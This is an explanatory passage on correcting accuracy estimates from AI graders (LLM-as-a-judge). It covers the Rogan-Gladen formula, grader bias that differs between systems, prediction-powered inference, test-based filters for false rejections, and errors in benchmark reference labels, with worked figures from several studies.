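true share = (observed share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Rogan and Gladen published this formula in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply it to AI graders. With a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.70, it changes the scores of two chatbots as follows:

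| | Chatbot A | Chatbot B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observed share correct | 80% | 90% | 10 points |
| Corrected share | 76.9% | 92.3% | 15.4 points |

Correction lowers Chatbot A's score because the grader passed 30% of its wrong answers. It raises Chatbot B's score because B gave few wrong answers, and the grader rejected more of its correct answers than it passed wrong ones. The two kinds of error would cancel out if 85.7% of a chatbot's answers were correct. Correction also widens the gap between the chatbots because this grader shrinks every real difference to 65% of its size (0.95 + 0.70 − 1).

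The correction applies only to the average. It can't show which answers the grader misjudged, so it doesn't help a student who received the wrong mark.

Sensitivity and specificity have to be estimated from answers that people have labeled. By Lee and colleagues' uncertainty formula, labeling 100 correct and 100 wrong answers would leave Chatbot A's corrected score uncertain by about 6 points in either direction, however many other answers the grader marked. The 15.4-point difference would be uncertain by only about 2.4 points, because an error in the estimated rates moves both scores together. To reduce labeling, Lee and colleagues suggest starting with about ten answers of each kind and using the results to decide which kind needs more.

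The correction becomes unstable when sensitivity and specificity add up to little more than 1, as they do for the code reviewer in the example. The reviewer flags 7.8% of all changes, including 33% of the defective ones and 5% of the sound ones. From these figures, the formula gives the correct defect rate of 10%. But if the company had estimated the false alarm rate at 6% instead of 5%, the formula would have given a defect rate of 6.7%, and an estimate of 4% would have given 13.1%.

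### When the grader judges two systems differently

The comparison of the two chatbots depends on the grader being equally accurate on both. Suppose the grader scores Chatbot A at 80% and Chatbot B at 82%, but recognizes only 50% of B's wrong answers because they are more fluent. A company that applied the grader's error rates on A to both chatbots would estimate that 76.9% of A's answers and 80.0% of B's are correct, putting B about 3 points ahead. Using the grader's specificity of 50% on B lowers B's estimate to 71.1%, about 6 points behind A.

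Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows a real case of this reversal. Two open models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, answered biology questions from the benchmark MMLU-Pro, and Gemma 3 was really 4.8 points more accurate. The grader, Mistral Large, was much worse at judging Gemma 3's answers. Its sensitivity and specificity added up to only 1.09 for Gemma 3, compared with 1.38 for Qwen. The estimates of Gemma 3's lead were:

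| Method | Estimated lead, in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Raw scores | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Formula with shared error rates | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Formula with separate error rates | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| Prediction-powered inference | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

Correcting with shared error rates made a wrong result much worse, and the resulting interval excluded the true value by a wide margin. Using separate error rates avoided this false confidence, but the interval was too wide to be useful. Gemma 4 31B, a grader from the same model family as Gemma 3, also ranked the two models in the wrong order.

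Prediction-powered inference identified the correct top system but overestimated its lead. This method starts with an estimate from human labels and uses the grader only to adjust it. Suppose people mark 75% of 200 answers from one chatbot correct, while the grader passes 78% of the same answers and 80% of 10,000 others. The labeled answers were apparently slightly worse than usual, so the method adds part of the 2-point difference to the human figure. If the grader passes 95% of correct answers and rejects 70% of incorrect ones, the method adds about 0.7 of the difference, for an estimate of 76.4%. If the grader is no better than chance, the method adds almost nothing, and the estimate stays close to 75%. The drawback is that people generally have to label answers from every system in the comparison.

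Fiedler recommends estimating the grader's error rates for each system before comparing the systems, and making a weaker claim if the rates differ. But a shared correction can mislead even when the rates seem similar. On math questions, the two models were almost equally accurate and the grader's error rates for them did not clearly differ, yet the shared correction still put Gemma 3 behind by 8.9 points, with an interval that excluded zero.

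The grader's accuracy may also vary from one question to another, a problem that *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) leaves for future work. Error rates measured on another task are even less reliable. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth among the 21 graders that Norman and colleagues tested on MT-Bench, but 20th on JudgeBench. Dev and colleagues advise benchmark developers to check their graders against experts in the relevant field before using them.

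### Modeling each grader's bias

In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) used human labels of a few models' output to estimate the accuracy of others. Fourteen language models wrote feedback on 366 faulty programs by high-school students, and the same models judged whether each piece was valid. People labeled all the feedback from six of the models. Labeling five of those sets took about 200 hours.

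The graders were very lenient. Most recognized over 96% of the valid feedback but less than 25% of the invalid feedback. Raw accuracy didn't reflect this, because only about 7.5% of the feedback was invalid. The models that Jin and Chen tested had the opposite bias and rejected a lot of correct code, so you can't infer much about a grader's leniency on one task from its leniency on another.

The worst single estimate of a model's share of valid feedback was off by 17.6 percentage points. A majority vote of the 14 graders reduced the largest error to 14.8 points, or to 4.8 after the researchers recovered missing or badly formatted judgments. A minority veto, which rejected feedback if at least four graders objected, reduced it to 2.8.

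The researchers then fitted a statistical model that estimated every grader's sensitivity and specificity together with every system's share of valid feedback. Without human labels, its largest error averaged 15.8 points. With labels for five systems, it estimated the sixth system's share to within 1.2 points on average.

This is a good result, but the task was easier than it looks, because the six true shares were all between 86.5% and 95.4%. Estimating each system's share as the mean of the other five would have been off by only about 2.3 points on average. The method also assumes that each grader's error rates are the same for every system. Jain and colleagues call this a strong assumption, and it was badly wrong in Fiedler's biology comparison. It may have held well enough here because the systems all wrote the same kind of feedback.

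### Running the code

Adding graders helps less when they make the same mistakes. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports that the errors of leading graders from different companies had an average correlation of 0.42 on RewardBench, about the same as among Google's Gemini models. Two such graders that each misjudged 6% of the answer pairs would both be wrong on 2.7% of them, compared with about 0.4% if their errors were independent.

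A test can settle some of these questions without another opinion. If the online shop runs its discount function on a $30 order with two $20 codes and gets −$10, the result confirms the reviewer's warning. A result of $0 shows only that the function works for this order. The test itself will be wrong if someone chose the wrong expected total.

Jin and Chen used tests to reduce the false alarms in their experiment on short programs. In their fix-guided filter, published in March 2026, a model that rejects a program must also propose a fix. Software then runs the original and the fixed program on the benchmark's tests and on extra tests that GPT-4o writes from the task description. The filter acts on the results as follows:

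| Original program | Fixed program | Filter's decision |
|---|---|---|
| Passes | Passes and behaves the same | Accept the original, because the fix was unnecessary |
| Passes | Fails | Accept the original, because the fix broke it |
| Fails | Passes | Keep the rejection |
| Fails | Fails | Use only the benchmark's tests and ask the model again up to twice; if this settles nothing, keep the rejection |

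On HumanEval, the set of 164 short tasks, the filter removed most of the false alarms for all five models:

| Model | Correct programs rejected, before | Correct programs rejected, after | Buggy programs accepted, before | Buggy programs accepted, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 70.7% | 23.2% | 0.0% | 1.8% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 25.0% | 5.8% | 7.8% | 6.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 46.0% | 8.7% | 1.9% | 3.1% |
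| Llama 3.1 8B | 82.3% | 27.4% | 4.9% | 6.1% |
| Mistral Small | 50.0% | 16.5% | 3.7% | 5.5% |

If Claude's rates held for the company's 1,000 changes, the filter would cut false alarms from 414 to about 78 and let through about one more of the 100 defects. Gemini's misses probably fell because of variation between runs, since the filter only turns rejections into acceptances. On the other two sets of tasks, the average share of correct programs rejected fell from 69.0% to 28.9% on one and from 51.0% to 24.0% on the other.

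However, much of this improvement probably came from the benchmark's own tests. A correct program should pass those, so running them alone would presumably have removed nearly all the false alarms. Mistakes in the tests that GPT-4o wrote may have caused some of the false alarms that remained.

The filter is least reliable in projects with few tests, where it would be most useful. Jin and Chen found that it let through more buggy programs when the existing tests were thin. It also never examines programs that the model accepted, so it can't reduce misses.

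### Proofs and quotations

A machine-checked proof can cover every possible input. A proof assistant could confirm that the shop's total never falls below zero for any order and any combination of discount codes, which no finite set of tests can show. But a function that always returned zero would also satisfy this statement, so the shop would have to add statements about how much each code should take off. A person would still have to judge whether those statements describe what the shop wants. The proof also holds only if the formal description matches the program that runs, including details such as how it rounds cents.

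For factual claims, the closest equivalent is to require the reviewer to quote the exact passage that supports its verdict. A program can confirm that the quoted words appear in the source, but not that they support the claim or that the source is right. Huang and colleagues warn that a research report can rely on an outdated or disputed study, which it could still quote accurately.

*Understanding DeepResearch via Reports* (2025) describes an automated way to check whether sources support the claims that cite them. The system extracts each claim and compares it with each cited source separately, so a claim that combines facts from two sources might fail both comparisons. Its average support score for a report differed from the experts' score by 0.29, out of a possible 2.

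The tests by Huang and colleagues suggest that requiring a single passage to support each claim would cause many false alarms in research reports. SAFE, an older AI claim checker that works from short search extracts, accepted only 40.6% of the supported claims. GPT-Researcher, which searches more widely, accepted 98.9% of them, but a third of all the claims it accepted were unsupported. DeepFact-Eval, the researchers' own system, uses detailed questions to examine whole documents. It accepted 88.2% of the supported claims, and 14.3% of all the claims it accepted were unsupported. All three ran on GPT-4.1. DeepFact-Eval cost about $1.16 per claim, or about $116 for a report with 100 claims.

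### When the reference label is wrong

All of these error rates depend on reference labels, which can be wrong too. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems that people had already screened. The audit covered 138 problems that models often failed to solve. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*, at least 59.4% of these had tests that reject correct solutions. That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the whole set. This flaw is probably less common among the other 362, since models usually pass their tests, but tests can also be flawed by accepting wrong solutions.

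Wrong labels matter more as reviewers improve. Suppose a reviewer is right about 95% of claims and the labels are right about 90%, with independent errors and only two possible verdicts. The reviewer will match the label 86% of the time. They will disagree in the other 14% of cases, and the label will be wrong in about two thirds of those.

When Huang and colleagues rechecked the cases in which DeepFact-Eval disagreed with two older sets of labels, its estimated accuracy rose from 84.6% to 94.7% on SciFact, a collection of scientific claims, and from 82.0% to 93.0% on Factcheck-Bench. But these rechecks could only raise the score, because they left out cases where the system's answer matched a wrong label.

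Huang and colleagues let AI systems challenge the labels in their benchmark. A system that disagrees with a label has to present evidence, and an expert then decides whether to change the label. Over three rounds with increasingly capable systems, the share of hidden claims with correct labels rose from 60.8% to 90.9%. The number of claims that needed an expert's attention fell from 621 at the start to 182 in the last round.

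The experts sometimes overruled the AI. The published breakdown, which judging by the totals covers the first round of challenges, shows that they corrected their answers on 32 of the 143 hidden claims after seeing a correct AI verdict. When the AI was wrong, they kept the right answer on 19 claims and were misled on four. Still, some of the later gains may reflect better AI systems more than better human judgment. The process may also favor DeepFact-Eval in comparisons with other checkers, because its challenges helped shape the labels.

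On another 16 hidden claims, the expert and the AI were both wrong at first, and the experts corrected none of these errors in that round. With ordinary claims, nobody would have known about such errors, because a challenge begins only when the AI disagrees with the label. To find them, someone would have to recheck a random sample of unchallenged labels.
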